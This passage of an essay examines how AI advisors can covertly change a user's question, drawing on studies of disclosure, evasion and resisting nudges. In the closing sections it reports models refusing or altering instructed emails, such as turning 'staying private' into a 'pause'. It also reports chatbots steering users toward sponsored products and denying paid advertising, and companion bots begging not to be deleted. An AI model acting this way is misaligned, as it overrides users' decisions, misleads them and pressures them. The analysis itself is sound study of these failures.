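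Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. The score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the labelled group, 39.9 percent reported bias, and they were usually right about which books it favoured. The rest may well have seen the labels without thinking of them as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed which books carried the label but didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them.

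The way the models persuaded people makes this more plausible. They praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the others or described them flatly. These ways of running down the alternatives were the strongest statistical predictors of whether someone chose the sponsored book, though this is only a correlation because the experiment did not control when the models used each technique. A label on the sponsored book does not warn the reader that the flat description of the book beside it is part of the promotion. In the scanner example, the advisor could disclose a commission on B and still do most of the harm by being lukewarm about A.

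After choosing, each person could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained what they had done, identified the sponsored books, and let people decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, including the labelled group, whose members had supposedly known about the promotion all along. They seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them.

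Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people who had kept their book went on keeping it, and they take this as a sign of real conviction, which may be too generous. The books cost $7.40 on average, and more than 60 percent of every group preferred the dollar even before the explanation, so many participants can't have cared much about the book they chose. Keeping a free book also doesn't show that someone would choose it again over the alternatives.

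### When people don't see the label

A disclosure can't help someone who doesn't notice it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter, without telling them that the study was about advertising. Some got an ordinary chatbot, some got one that worked products into its replies, and some got one that did the same but showed a small "Sponsored" link in the corner, which opened an explanation of why the user was seeing the advertisement. The researchers tested each version with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

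About half of the people who had the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. Many people noticed brand names in the replies but took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Some thought the advertisers' web addresses were references. People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements.

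The link did affect people's opinions. Those in the labelled groups trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to adopt its suggestions. This is slightly at odds with the book experiment, where labels had no significant effect on choices. But Tang and colleagues relied on ratings and comments rather than a real choice between products, and had only about 30 people in each version. People may also trust an advisor less but still take its advice, particularly when they have no other information.

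Far more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements than clicked on the link. Some asked it to remove the ads, and one asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a fish oil brand. Another complained that the chatbot had said no when they asked whether it was being paid to advertise. This suggests that the disclosure should be in the reply, where people are already reading and can ask about it. It also suggests that an advisor fails the explicitness test if it puts a notice on the page but gives a misleading answer to a direct question.

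### Disclosure can make the advisor worse

So far, the advisor has behaved much the same with or without the disclosure, but this may not hold for people. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisors who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Only some clients of the advisors paid for high estimates knew about this incentive.

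Advisors with a reason to push the estimate up exaggerated more when they knew the client had been told about their conflict of interest. Clients discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made worse estimates than clients who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say, or because they feel that having warned the client frees them to pursue their own interest.

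The scanner advisor might do the same. After announcing that energy is a personal cause, they might feel entitled to argue for B as strongly as they can, leaving the manager to guess how much to allow for their enthusiasm.

The book experiment found little sign of this in AI systems. Salvi and colleagues found that the models used nearly the same persuasive techniques with and without labels, with one clear exception: some models treated the sponsorship as a point in the book's favour, as though a publisher would only pay to promote a good book. But the researchers had already told the models to push hard, which left little room to push harder. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do under milder instructions, if it could decide for itself how far a disclosure excused it.

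### From choosing a book to changing a question

No advisor in these experiments changed the question and said so. There are reasons to think disclosure would work either better or worse in that case.

The main reason for optimism is that a principal who learns that the question has changed knows what to do about it. The manager can ask which scanner gives more scans per euro, and that question has a right answer. By contrast, a reader who learns that a publisher has paid to promote a novel can't easily work out how much less they would have wanted it without the promotion, and there is no correct answer to compare their choice with. The manager also has more reason to look carefully at a warning, because the hospital is spending a million euros and the reader is only choosing a free ebook.

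However, people have had years of practice with the word "Sponsored" and know roughly what an advertiser wants. An advisor who says "I'd like to step back and ask a different question" may sound thoughtful, and the manager may trust the advice more. The new question may also raise a real consideration. If the manager has started to worry about the hospital's energy use, learning the advisor's motives won't reduce that use. People often ask for advice on careers and relationships without stating a criterion, so they have no original answer to go back to.

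Also, the labelled chatbots in the experiments were still following instructions to steer people strongly towards particular books. An honest advisor would disclose the change and then describe both scanners fairly, and we can't tell from these results how a manager would respond to that.

Finally, a change of mind is harder to interpret when the advisor changes the question. Salvi's team chose the sponsored books at random, so a large shift towards them had to come from the promotion. If managers often switch to B after hearing about energy, some may be switching because they remembered what their board had promised. An experiment could separate the effect of promotion from that of a useful reminder by telling some participants in advance that energy matters to their hospital and others that it doesn't, and varying whether the advisor discloses the change, the reason for it and its own interest.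 A good disclosure should reduce switching among participants told that energy doesn't matter, without discouraging the others from switching.

### What disclosure makes possible

The explicitness test does little to guarantee that the principal has escaped the advisor's influence, but it is better at giving people something to dispute. If an advisor says "I'm answering a different question because your board promised to cut energy use," the manager can challenge the promise, its relevance or the change itself. A manager who hears only "B is the better scanner for you" has to suspect a problem before raising one. Failure to suspect bias was the main obstacle in the book experiment. Only 22.3 percent of people who faced unlabelled persuasion noticed any bias, but the books they then named were sponsored about 80 percent of the time.

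Disclosure also helps people outside the conversation. An auditor who has the question and the reply can check whether the advisor said it was changing the question, and can compare its stated reason with the company's instructions. If the advisor claims to have no commercial interest but was instructed to promote scanner B, the auditor has caught it in a false statement. An advisor that says nothing about its interests is harder to catch, because the auditor has to infer the steering from many replies.

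Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels and warnings are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest auditing the instructions that companies give their models, limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use, and separating recommendations from commercial aims. In an article republished by Inside Retail, two members of the team behind the advertising study report that OpenAI has promised something like that separation for ChatGPT: it was introducing advertisements but said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. If a company keeps such a promise, its chatbot will give a user the same answer regardless of who is advertising.

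The scanner advisor could do the same for a personal cause by still giving the figures for scans per euro. The manager can't learn what the hospital would give up for the advisor's cause just from an announcement that the question has changed.

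## Does the principal still get an answer to the original question?

A reply can be true and useful without answering the principal's question. A manager who asks which scanner gives more scans per euro and is told that scanner B uses less electricity has learned something, but still doesn't have an answer. The answer test therefore needs a definition of an answer that doesn't depend on whether the reply sounded responsive.

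### What counts as an answer

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question sets up a choice between the propositions that could answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* points out that the hard part is deciding which propositions those are, and Hamblin gave no clear rule for that. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, the reply might be "Paul", "only Paul and Nina", "some girls from my class" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory counts only the first as a possible answer, without making clear why.

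Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof took a different approach in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), treating a question as a way of dividing all the ways the world might be into cells. Two possible situations belong in the same cell if the full, true answer to the question is the same in both. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, uses these cells to define complete and partial answers. Suppose the only people Mary could have invited are Alice and Grace. "Who did Mary invite?" then has four cells: both of them, only Alice, only Grace, or nobody. "Only Alice" is a complete answer because it leaves one cell. "Not Grace" is a partial answer because it rules out two cells and leaves two.

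The manager's question has three possible answers: scanner A gives more scans per euro, scanner B gives more, or they give the same number. The reply "Scanner A" leaves only the first. "They aren't equal" rules out the third and leaves two. "B is more sustainable" rules out none, because it could be true in all three cases.

The definition needs adjusting to fit advice. It allows false answers, so "scanner B" would be a complete answer too. The answer test therefore has to require the advisor's honest view. Advisors are also often unsure. One who says "probably A, but I don't trust the manufacturer's scan numbers" has strictly ruled out nothing, yet this may be the best answer anybody could give. An advisor who tells the principal how likely the cells are should count as having answered.

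The cells also depend on exactly what the principal asked. If the manager had asked how many scans per €1,000 each machine gives, "scanner A" would be only a partial answer. A manager weighing cost against energy needs those figures, because it is hard to decide whether B's energy savings are worth it without knowing that A gives 11 percent more scans per €1,000.

Roberts's theory also helps to distinguish a change of question from a step towards answering the original one. A smaller question is such a step only if a complete answer to it would at least partly answer the larger one, given what the speakers already know. By that rule, asking how much electricity each scanner uses is a step towards working out scans per euro only if the manager's prices leave out the power bill.

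A principal can also infer an answer that the advisor never stated, because people assume that a reply is relevant to their question and fill in whatever would make it so. The lecture slides for *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* give the example of someone who has lost a wallet and asks a friend, "Do you know where it is?" The friend replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." The wallet's owner will probably hear this as "No, but I saw it on the kitchen table", yet the friend could say it without lying even after hiding the wallet. Similarly, "B is the better scanner for you" rules out none of the manager's three cells, but the manager can easily mistake it for an answer. That is worse than getting no answer, because the manager will stop looking for one.

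### Listeners often miss a switch between similar questions

Rogers and Norton (2011) found in *The Artful Dodger* that people often don't notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In the first of four experiments, 333 people watched a short clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same speech about universal health care in every version, but some viewers saw him asked about health care and others saw him asked about illegal drugs. Afterwards, the viewers tried to identify the topic of the question from a list of four.

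Among viewers with no special instructions, 88 percent picked the right topic when the speech answered the question, but only 39 percent did when it dodged the question. Guessing would have produced 25 percent. Of all the viewers who saw the dodge, including those with instructions, 40 percent thought the question had been about health care. In a separate group who only read the speech, 94 percent could tell which question it fitted, so the speech itself wasn't confusing.

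Rogers and Norton suggest that people miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like the speaker. Viewers told to watch for dodging did much better, with 69 percent remembering the drugs question. Dodges were also easier to spot when the answer's topic was further from the question's. In the second experiment, 54 percent of listeners remembered the drugs question, while 70 percent remembered a question about the War on Terror. Keeping the text of the question on the screen during the speech helped most, with 88 percent remembering it, compared with 39 percent when the text didn't stay up.

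Dodging to a similar question did not clearly lower listeners' opinion of the speaker. In the second experiment, they rated how trustworthy, likeable, honest and capable he was, on a scale from 1 to 6. He scored 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he gave the health care speech in reply to the drugs question, a difference that could easily be chance. He scored 2.75 when he gave the same speech in reply to a question about terrorism. In the third experiment, he scored lower for answering the right question with plenty of "um"s and "uh"s (2.78) than for fluently answering the wrong one (3.24). An advisor who cares about ratings therefore has some reason to prefer a fluent answer to a similar question over a halting answer to the one asked.

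The hospital manager has one advantage over these viewers, because people probably remember their own questions better than a stranger's. Rogers and Norton think taking part in the conversation could make people more alert, but could also take up the attention they need to spot a dodge. The experiments measured memory of the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing the dodge. A manager can remember asking about scans per euro and still think a speech about sustainability answered the question.

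A chat window keeps the question visible until a long reply pushes it off the screen. But Rogers and Norton warn that a vague reminder of the question may make things worse. If a broadcaster's caption says only "the economy", a speech on almost any economic topic will seem to fit. Similarly, an advisor who starts with "On your question about value for money" could go on to discuss running costs, resale prices or environmental impact and still seem to be answering it.

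### Sorting the ways of not answering

In 2003, Peter Bull found that politicians explicitly answered 39 to 46 percent of the questions in televised interviews, while other people answered 70 to 89 percent. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. They ran a competition to build software that detects evasive answers, using a classification they had introduced in 2024. Their data came from 287 interviews with the last four US presidents up to 2023, which they split into 3,445 question-and-answer pairs.

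Three trained annotators, supervised by a political scientist, gave each answer one of nine labels. The labels fall into three groups, which *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) defines. A clear reply directly answers the question. An ambivalent reply is related to the question but is indirect, unclear or incomplete. A clear non-reply clearly doesn't answer the question. The table groups the labels as *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) does and gives an invented reply to the manager's question for each label.

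| Group | Label | Reply to "Which scanner gives more scans per euro?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Scanner A." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "If I were watching the budget, I'd buy A." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Both are good value for a hospital your size." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Well, they aren't equal." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Choosing a scanner is a big decision." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Cost matters, but the real question is which scanner is sustainable." |
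| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss the manufacturers' prices." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know what B costs." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean over five years or ten?" |

All three kinds of clear non-reply let the manager know that the question is still open. Covert substitution is much more likely to come from ambivalent replies, which can pass for answers. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59 percent of the presidents' answers in the competition's training data were ambivalent, 31 percent were clear replies and 10 percent were clear non-replies.

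People find the ambivalent group hardest to judge. Thomas and colleagues had all three annotators label the same 317 answers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.65 to 0.71 for distinguishing ambivalent replies from either of the others. It was lower still for some pairs of labels within the ambivalent group, including 0.43 for "general" and "implicit".

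Software had similar trouble. Teams were scored from 0 to 1, with every category weighted equally and both missed cases and false alarms penalised. The best score was 0.89 for the three groups but 0.68 for the nine labels. The 0.68 only matched a model that the organisers had already published. The scoring was also generous, since a label counted as correct if any annotator had chosen it. The winning system picked one of the nine labels first and used it to determine the group, so looking for a particular kind of evasion may be easier than judging in general whether a reply is clear.

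The competition provides some evidence that an outsider could apply the answer test, at least to replies that plainly do or don't answer the question. But a reply labelled clear can still be false. The labels also don't show why someone avoided a question, and Thomas and colleagues warn against treating them as judgements of a speaker's honesty. A president who dodges a question usually faces an interviewer who can press for an answer, whereas an advisor's client may not realise that the advisor has dodged.

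### When is it all right not to answer?

Sometimes a question has no correct answer. The manager might ask which scanner gives more scans per euro when the manufacturer has stopped selling B, so B has no price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel say a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. The encyclopedia calls denying such a statement a "corrective answer". Most theorists don't count this as a direct answer, but it is what the manager needs. A patient who asks which antacid is best for a crushing pain down the left arm also needs a corrective answer, because no antacid treats a heart attack.

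This definition is stricter than the everyday idea of a mistaken assumption. The manager who expects to use every scan a machine can do may be wrong about the number of patients, but the question still has an answer. The advisor can correct the mistake and answer the question: "A, if you run both machines at full capacity. With only 40,000 patients, it's B." Under the stricter definition, the manager's question also doesn't assume that cost is all that matters, because A gives more scans per euro whether or not anyone should care about that. The advisor therefore can't use this common objection as an excuse for not answering.

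An advisor may also know too little to answer. The manager might not have said how long the hospital will keep the scanner, or whether the price includes maintenance. *Building a Dataset for Automatically Learning* (2022) proposes that question-answering software detect ambiguous questions and ask for clarification instead of guessing. If there are only two or three likely readings, it may be quicker to answer each one, such as "A is better over five years, but B is better if you'll replace it after two."

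Advisors can also use clarifying questions to change the subject. "How important is sustainability to you?" sounds like a request for information, but no reply to it would affect which scanner gives more scans per euro. It would be unfair to withhold an answer until the manager replies, though the question may still be worth asking afterward. The advisor can fairly wait for a reply to "Does this price include the power bill?" because that reply could change the answer.

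Finally, there are questions an advisor isn't allowed to answer. Perhaps the advisor knows about a secret discount on B from working for another hospital. A pharmacist may have to leave a question to a doctor, and an AI system may have instructions to stay off certain topics. The advisor then owes the principal a statement that the question is going unanswered and, where possible, the reason:

> "I can't compare these on cost, because I know some of the prices in confidence. Both manufacturers will give you a quote if you ask."

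If the reason is confidential too, "I can't answer that" is still useful, because the manager then knows to ask someone else. Talking about sustainability instead would protect the secret just as well, but the manager might never realise the cost comparison was missing.

In Roberts's theory, people who accept a question remain committed to it until they have answered it or found that they can't answer it for now. An advisor who tells the principal "I can't answer that" makes it clear that the commitment has ended. Such remarks about the conversation itself are often the most honest contribution an advisor can make. But "I can't answer that" doesn't answer anything the principal asked, and Roberts's theory expects each contribution to address the question under discussion. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that the theory therefore makes false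 predictions about remarks on the conversation itself.

An advisor who could answer, but would rather talk about energy, has none of these excuses. Saying "I'm not going to compare them on cost, because I think energy matters more" is honest and passes the explicitness test, but it fails the answer test because the advisor could have answered. A consultant may turn down work on principle, and the manager can hire another one, but a consultant who turns down the question shouldn't be treated as having answered it.

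### Answering in name only

An advisor can include an answer and still make sure that it does little good:

> "Hospitals use a lot of energy, and patients are starting to notice. Scanner B's makers designed it with this in mind, and it will help you meet whatever targets come next. A gives slightly more scans per euro, though not enough to matter. B is a scanner any modern hospital would be proud to own."

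The third sentence answers the manager's question completely, since it leaves only one cell. But it comes after two sentences about something else, gives no figures, and makes a judgement the manager should make. The difference described as "not enough to matter" is 5,000 scans for every million euros the hospital spends. Readers may also infer from the lukewarm wording that cost isn't worth considering.

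Changing the criteria without saying so is harder to catch. Suppose the advisor thinks the price of a scanner should include the environmental damage it causes, and puts the damage at €300,000 for Scanner A and €100,000 for Scanner B. Scanner A now costs €1.5 million and gives 40 scans per €1,000, while Scanner B costs €1 million and gives 40.5. The advisor reports, "Scanner B gives more scans per euro."

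That reply is short and direct, and it uses the manager's own words. An annotator in the political study would presumably have labelled it explicit. But the advisor has answered a different question by including environmental damage in the euro figure, and the manager has no reason to suspect it. The same method could be reasonable if the advisor explained it, since some hospitals want to count that damage.

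People also change criteria for less principled reasons. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* accuses many statisticians of replacing a researcher's question with a mathematically easier one. It calls this an "error of the third kind", giving the right answer to the wrong question. Such a statistician may have picked a convenient method and forgotten that it changed the question, so they wouldn't think to mention it. An advisor like this could honestly deny having an agenda.

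### Making the answer count

Three requirements would rule out most of these replies: the advisor should answer the question as asked before raising another, make that answer easy to find and understand, and use the principal's stated criteria. This reply meets all of them:

> "Scanner A gives more scans per euro. Over five years, it gives 50 scans for every €1,000, against 45 for B. I used only the prices and scan numbers you gave me. B uses less electricity, so if your hospital is trying to save energy, that could be a reason to choose it anyway."

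If the answer comes first, the manager already knows how the scanners compare on cost when the advisor brings up electricity. It is also easy to check whether the advisor has done this. But an advisor can open with "A, technically" and still spend the next five paragraphs on B. The rule needs an exception for emergencies and for questions with no correct answer, and an advisor may be tempted to stretch that exception. Putting the answer first can also do harm if the principal stops reading there. A manager who sees "scanner A" and closes the window will miss the warning about patient numbers, so in that case the answer and the warning belong in the same sentence.

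Prominence is harder to define. One check, borrowed from Rogers and Norton, is whether someone who has read the reply can say what the question was and what the answer to it was. They should also be able to give the size of the difference if they will have to weigh it against something else. This is better than requiring equal space for both topics, since "scanner A" takes two words and an unfamiliar problem may take a page to explain. The check would catch the buried answer if readers forgot it, but it would miss a reply that readers remember perfectly and that describes B with enthusiasm and A without any.

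Using the principal's criteria means naming them in the principal's own words and showing what went into the comparison. If the advisor showed the €1.5 million figure, the manager would see at once that it isn't the price of scanner A. This is the only one of the three requirements that addresses silently changed criteria, but it relies on the advisor to list every change. It also doesn't prevent an advisor from choosing convenient inputs, such as the more optimistic of two estimates of how many scans B can do. And a stated criterion may be a poor guide to what the principal wants. A manager who asks about scans per euro may really want to shorten the waiting list this year. A faithful calculation over five years could then be irrelevant.

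All three requirements are easiest to apply when the principal has stated a criterion. Someone who asks "Should I take this job?" hasn't said what would make yes or no the right answer, so an advisor who replies by discussing work-life balance may be changing the question or making a reasonable start on it. The test can still require the advisor to say whether they would take the job, or admit that they don't have a view. It can also require them to say which considerations led to their view, as in "I'd take it, mainly because you said you were bored. If you care more about the pay, I'd stay where you are."

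## How easily can the principal decline the reframing?

An advisor can tell the manager that scanner A gives more scans per euro, openly suggest thinking about energy instead, and then keep suggesting it until the manager gives in. The decline test is meant to catch this. Since the manager can always say no, the test is how hard it is to do so and whether the advisor respects the answer.

### What makes an influence easy to resist?

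Thaler and Sunstein wrote that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai (2013) proposed one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. On his account, a person can easily resist an influence if they can notice the pressure, can stop themselves from going along with it, and aren't in circumstances that make either much harder. Such circumstances include time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deference to someone who seems to have authority. One of Saghai's examples is a television advertisement that lists a drug's side effects in a monotone while showing butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily, because the pictures distract them from the words.

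*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* points out that "easily" could mean that resisting takes no unusual willpower or that it takes no unusual skill. A manager needs willpower to resist an advisor who nags, but needs skill at spotting loaded phrases to resist one who calls sustainability "the real question."

Saghai is mainly concerned with policies that affect whole populations, so he asks what the average person could resist. An advisor talks to one person and can often tell when that person is tired, new to the job or late for a meeting. It seems fair to expect the advisor to take that into account.

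The definition works less well for people who haven't made up their minds. It depends on whether someone could resist if they didn't want to go along, and a person with no view yet has no basis for resisting. Saghai first said that his criterion doesn't apply to influences that create a preference from nothing. After criticism, he accepted in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. This matters for advice because people often ask for it when they are undecided. The hospital manager can go back to scans per euro, but someone who asks "Should I take this job?" may have no earlier position to defend.

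### Declining in a conversation

Saghai's account can be turned into four conditions for a conversation with an advisor:

- The principal knows that there is something to decline.
- One short reply is enough to decline it.
- The advisor then returns to the question as asked and works on it as hard as before.
- The advisor doesn't bring the reframing up again unless something new has come up.

The conditions about what the advisor does after a refusal go beyond Saghai's definition. A cafeteria shelf stays the same when a customer ignores the salad, but an advisor can respond by sulking or trying again.

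Suppose the manager hears about B's lower electricity use and replies, "We only care about cost." A good advisor might answer:

> "Then buy A. Before you sign, ask both manufacturers what maintenance costs after the second year, because that could change the result."

This advisor is still looking for ways to help with the manager's question. An advisor who replies "A, then" and offers nothing more penalizes the manager for declining, as does one who agrees to drop energy but mentions "A's heavier footprint" three messages later. But if the manager later says that the hospital's electricity price is about to double, the advisor has a new reason to bring up energy.

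De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, would say that people can easily resist an influence without knowing about it. They imagine a company whose boss puts unhealthy snacks at eye level so that his workers will buy them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys that. He has resisted the nudge without effort, though he doesn't know it exists.

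Jacob's case shows that awareness isn't always necessary, but he already knew what he wanted and could see all the food, advantages that a principal often lacks. A manager who hears only that B is the sustainable choice can't simply pick the cheaper scanner, because she asked the advisor to find out which one that was. So a principal talking with an advisor usually does need to know that the question has changed.

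De Marco and Douglas also doubt that disclosure generally makes an influence easier to resist. If an employer tells workers that it enrolled them in a pension plan to help them save, they may take that as a recommendation and find it harder to opt out. Similarly, an advisor who tells the manager "I'm raising energy because I think it matters here" reveals the reframing but also adds the advisor's authority to it.

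### The discomfort of saying no

Disclosing a personal interest can make advice even harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired up 240 strangers in Pittsburgh and had one person in each pair advise the other on which of two lotteries to enter. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a pilot study preferred it. The choosers saw the full list of prizes, so they could judge for themselves. Some advisors received a lottery entry of their own only if the chooser picked B.

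When these advisors kept quiet about their incentive, 42 percent of choosers picked B. When the advisors disclosed it, 76 percent did. Among people whose advisor recommended B, those who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about turning the recommendation down. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street. The advisor had only said, in effect, "I gain if you choose B", but the chooser heard it as a request to choose B.

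Clients may also worry that a refusal will sound like an accusation. A patient can have many reasons to turn down a drug trial, but once the doctor has mentioned receiving a fee for enrolling patients, saying no can seem to imply that the fee has swayed the doctor's judgement.

In the first experiment, the advisor was present while the chooser decided. In others, Sah and colleagues found less pressure to comply when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Pressure also fell when the disclosure came from someone else, or when the advisor and the chooser didn't both know that it had taken place. A scanner advisor could therefore make declining easier by giving the manager the figures and leaving before the manager decides.

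The prizes were small, and few people would give up a better scanner to spare a stranger's feelings. The effect may also be weaker with an AI advisor, since it earns no commission and the user can close the window. But software can create a similar discomfort. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public complaints about AI assistants. One came from a person who had planned to delete some companion chatbots but put it off after they produced messages full of crying and begging.

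### Ideas that stay after people reject them

A suggestion stays in the principal's mind even after they decline it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who had seen it stop at 65. The number on the wheel, which psychologists call an anchor, affected people's guesses even though it obviously had nothing to do with the question.

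People also hold on to conclusions after learning that the evidence for them was false. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after the researchers admitted this, people given high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. Something similar happened in the advance directive experiment, where the default answers still affected people's choices when they later filled in a blank form.

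Sah and colleagues cite anchoring as one reason advice can affect people who know it is biased. If the scanner advisor claims that A causes €300,000 of environmental damage, the manager may reject the figure but still feel that A is expensive. That impression can influence the decision even if the advisor drops the subject.

This can be useful. If the advisor has warned the manager that there won't be enough patients to fill scanner A, it helps if the manager remembers the warning even after dismissing it. But an advisor can't fully take back a false or irrelevant point, so it should check that a point is true and relevant before raising it. Answering the original question first may also help, because the manager then has a sound figure in mind before hearing a doubtful one.

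### When the principal can't judge without the advisor

Saghai, in his reply to critics, describes a voter who sees a political campaign's misleading statistics, senses that something is wrong, and easily resists believing the claim. But the voter doesn't know enough about statistics to interpret the numbers correctly, so they may rely on another poor shortcut and form a false belief anyway.

A manager who relies on the advisor for all the figures is in the same position. They can reject the talk of sustainability, but then they have to guess about cost or trust the same person's answer. Saying "feel free to ignore this" does little to help unless the advisor also reduces this dependence by showing the calculation, saying where the numbers came from, and naming someone else who could check them.

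Dependence can also grow over time. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, worry that people who use an AI system heavily may stop forming their own reasons and stop consulting anyone who might disagree. They add that "gentle repetition" can make a course of action feel like the user's own idea, which is a reason not to keep reviving a reframing, however politely. Their argument is conceptual and they don't test it. They conclude that a user's consent is no evidence that the decision was the user's own. That seems too strong, since agreement is some evidence when the user has other sources and has turned the advisor down before, though it is much weaker evidence when the user has never said no.

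### An executive asks how to divide up computing power

Forethought's April 2026 note includes an invented dialogue showing how Forethought would like an AI advisor to behave. A senior OpenAI executive is about to meet the leaders of four teams, who all want more computing power for the next three months. The teams work on evaluations, capabilities, product and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). AI now does most of the thinking work that staff used to do, so the executive says the decision feels unusually important and asks how to make it and how to handle the meeting.

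The AI replies that allocating computing power is now much like allocating staff. It asks whether the decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting, and says that the split between capabilities and alignment matters enormously for the company's mission. Then it asks whether the executive can change the meeting or just wants advice on the allocation.

The reframing is hard for the executive to miss, because the AI says outright that it wonders whether lobbying in a meeting is "the right frame". Declining is also easy, since the AI offers it as one of two options in its closing question. But the executive is about to enter the meeting and has to use a turn to get back to the original question. Saghai thinks time pressure is one of the circumstances that make an influence harder to resist. A provisional allocation in the first reply would have made declining easier. The AI has also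 narrowed the choice, without saying so, by discussing only two of the four teams.

The executive answers that delay would be annoying, there is no time for a long process, and they want to know what to decide. The AI accepts this without asking them to defend it. It says it would lean towards "a meaningful increase for alignment", and admits that this is partly because alignment research could benefit society, not only because of OpenAI's near-term priorities.

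The admission is honest, and the executive hasn't yet rejected this consideration, so the AI isn't going back on its concession. But the executive can't easily decline the AI's view without losing the answer too. The executive doesn't know what the AI would recommend on OpenAI's near-term priorities alone, or how large a "meaningful increase" is. The recommendation also omits the evaluations and product teams, which had asked for computing power too. Two allocations would have been better, one based on the company's priorities and one that also counted the benefit to society.

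The AI also suggests telling the team leaders that the process for these decisions should be reviewed. The executive has just declined to rethink the process, and nothing new has come up. But the executive's objection was about time, and this suggestion wouldn't delay anything. One such suggestion seems acceptable, but another would be nagging.

Next, the executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense", says the company has never had an important alignment failure, and asks how to present a minimal allocation. The AI says it disagrees on one point. It grants that the worries can sound like science fiction, but says many experts, including some of OpenAI's leaders, take them seriously, and asks whether the executive should give those views some weight. Then it offers an honest way to explain the low allocation.

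Raising alignment again is fair, because the executive has made a new claim and a new request. The remark about OpenAI's leaders is relevant, though it may also imply that the boss won't be pleased. Most importantly, the AI doesn't make its help depend on whether the executive agrees. We can't judge whether it helps as well as it would have with a large allocation, because Forethought puts an ellipsis where the explanation would go. The omission matters because an advisor could easily appear to give in and still get its way by giving a half-hearted explanation.

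### When the principal has already decided

Sometimes a principal has finished taking advice and only wants the advisor to carry out a decision. Yang uses "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its picture of a user, built up from earlier exchanges, override the user's current instruction without the user's permission.

Yang tested six models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations, the executive defended the removal for ten rounds, sometimes expressing doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the removal and then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. The executive never explained the change of mind.

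The models failed to supply the text in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied it in 4 of its 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When Yang made the same requests to five of the models without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times. Of the 197 texts the models supplied after a conversation, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for. Most of these softened the message without reversing the decision.

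The model did worse in a second scenario. A founder talked through taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

A good human assistant might also question such a sudden reversal, and the founder could then answer. When an email instead changes "we're staying private" to "we're pausing", the founder can object only if they notice the change. The models could also have done the task and waited to be asked for their opinions. When Yang invited their views after the requests about Alex, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the earlier conversation, including all 45 from GPT-5.5.

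Yang then studied how people respond to this kind of behaviour. In a simulated scenario, 360 US adults managed a $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After the startup's lead investor withdrew $6,000, all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a different decision | Sent nothing |
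|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
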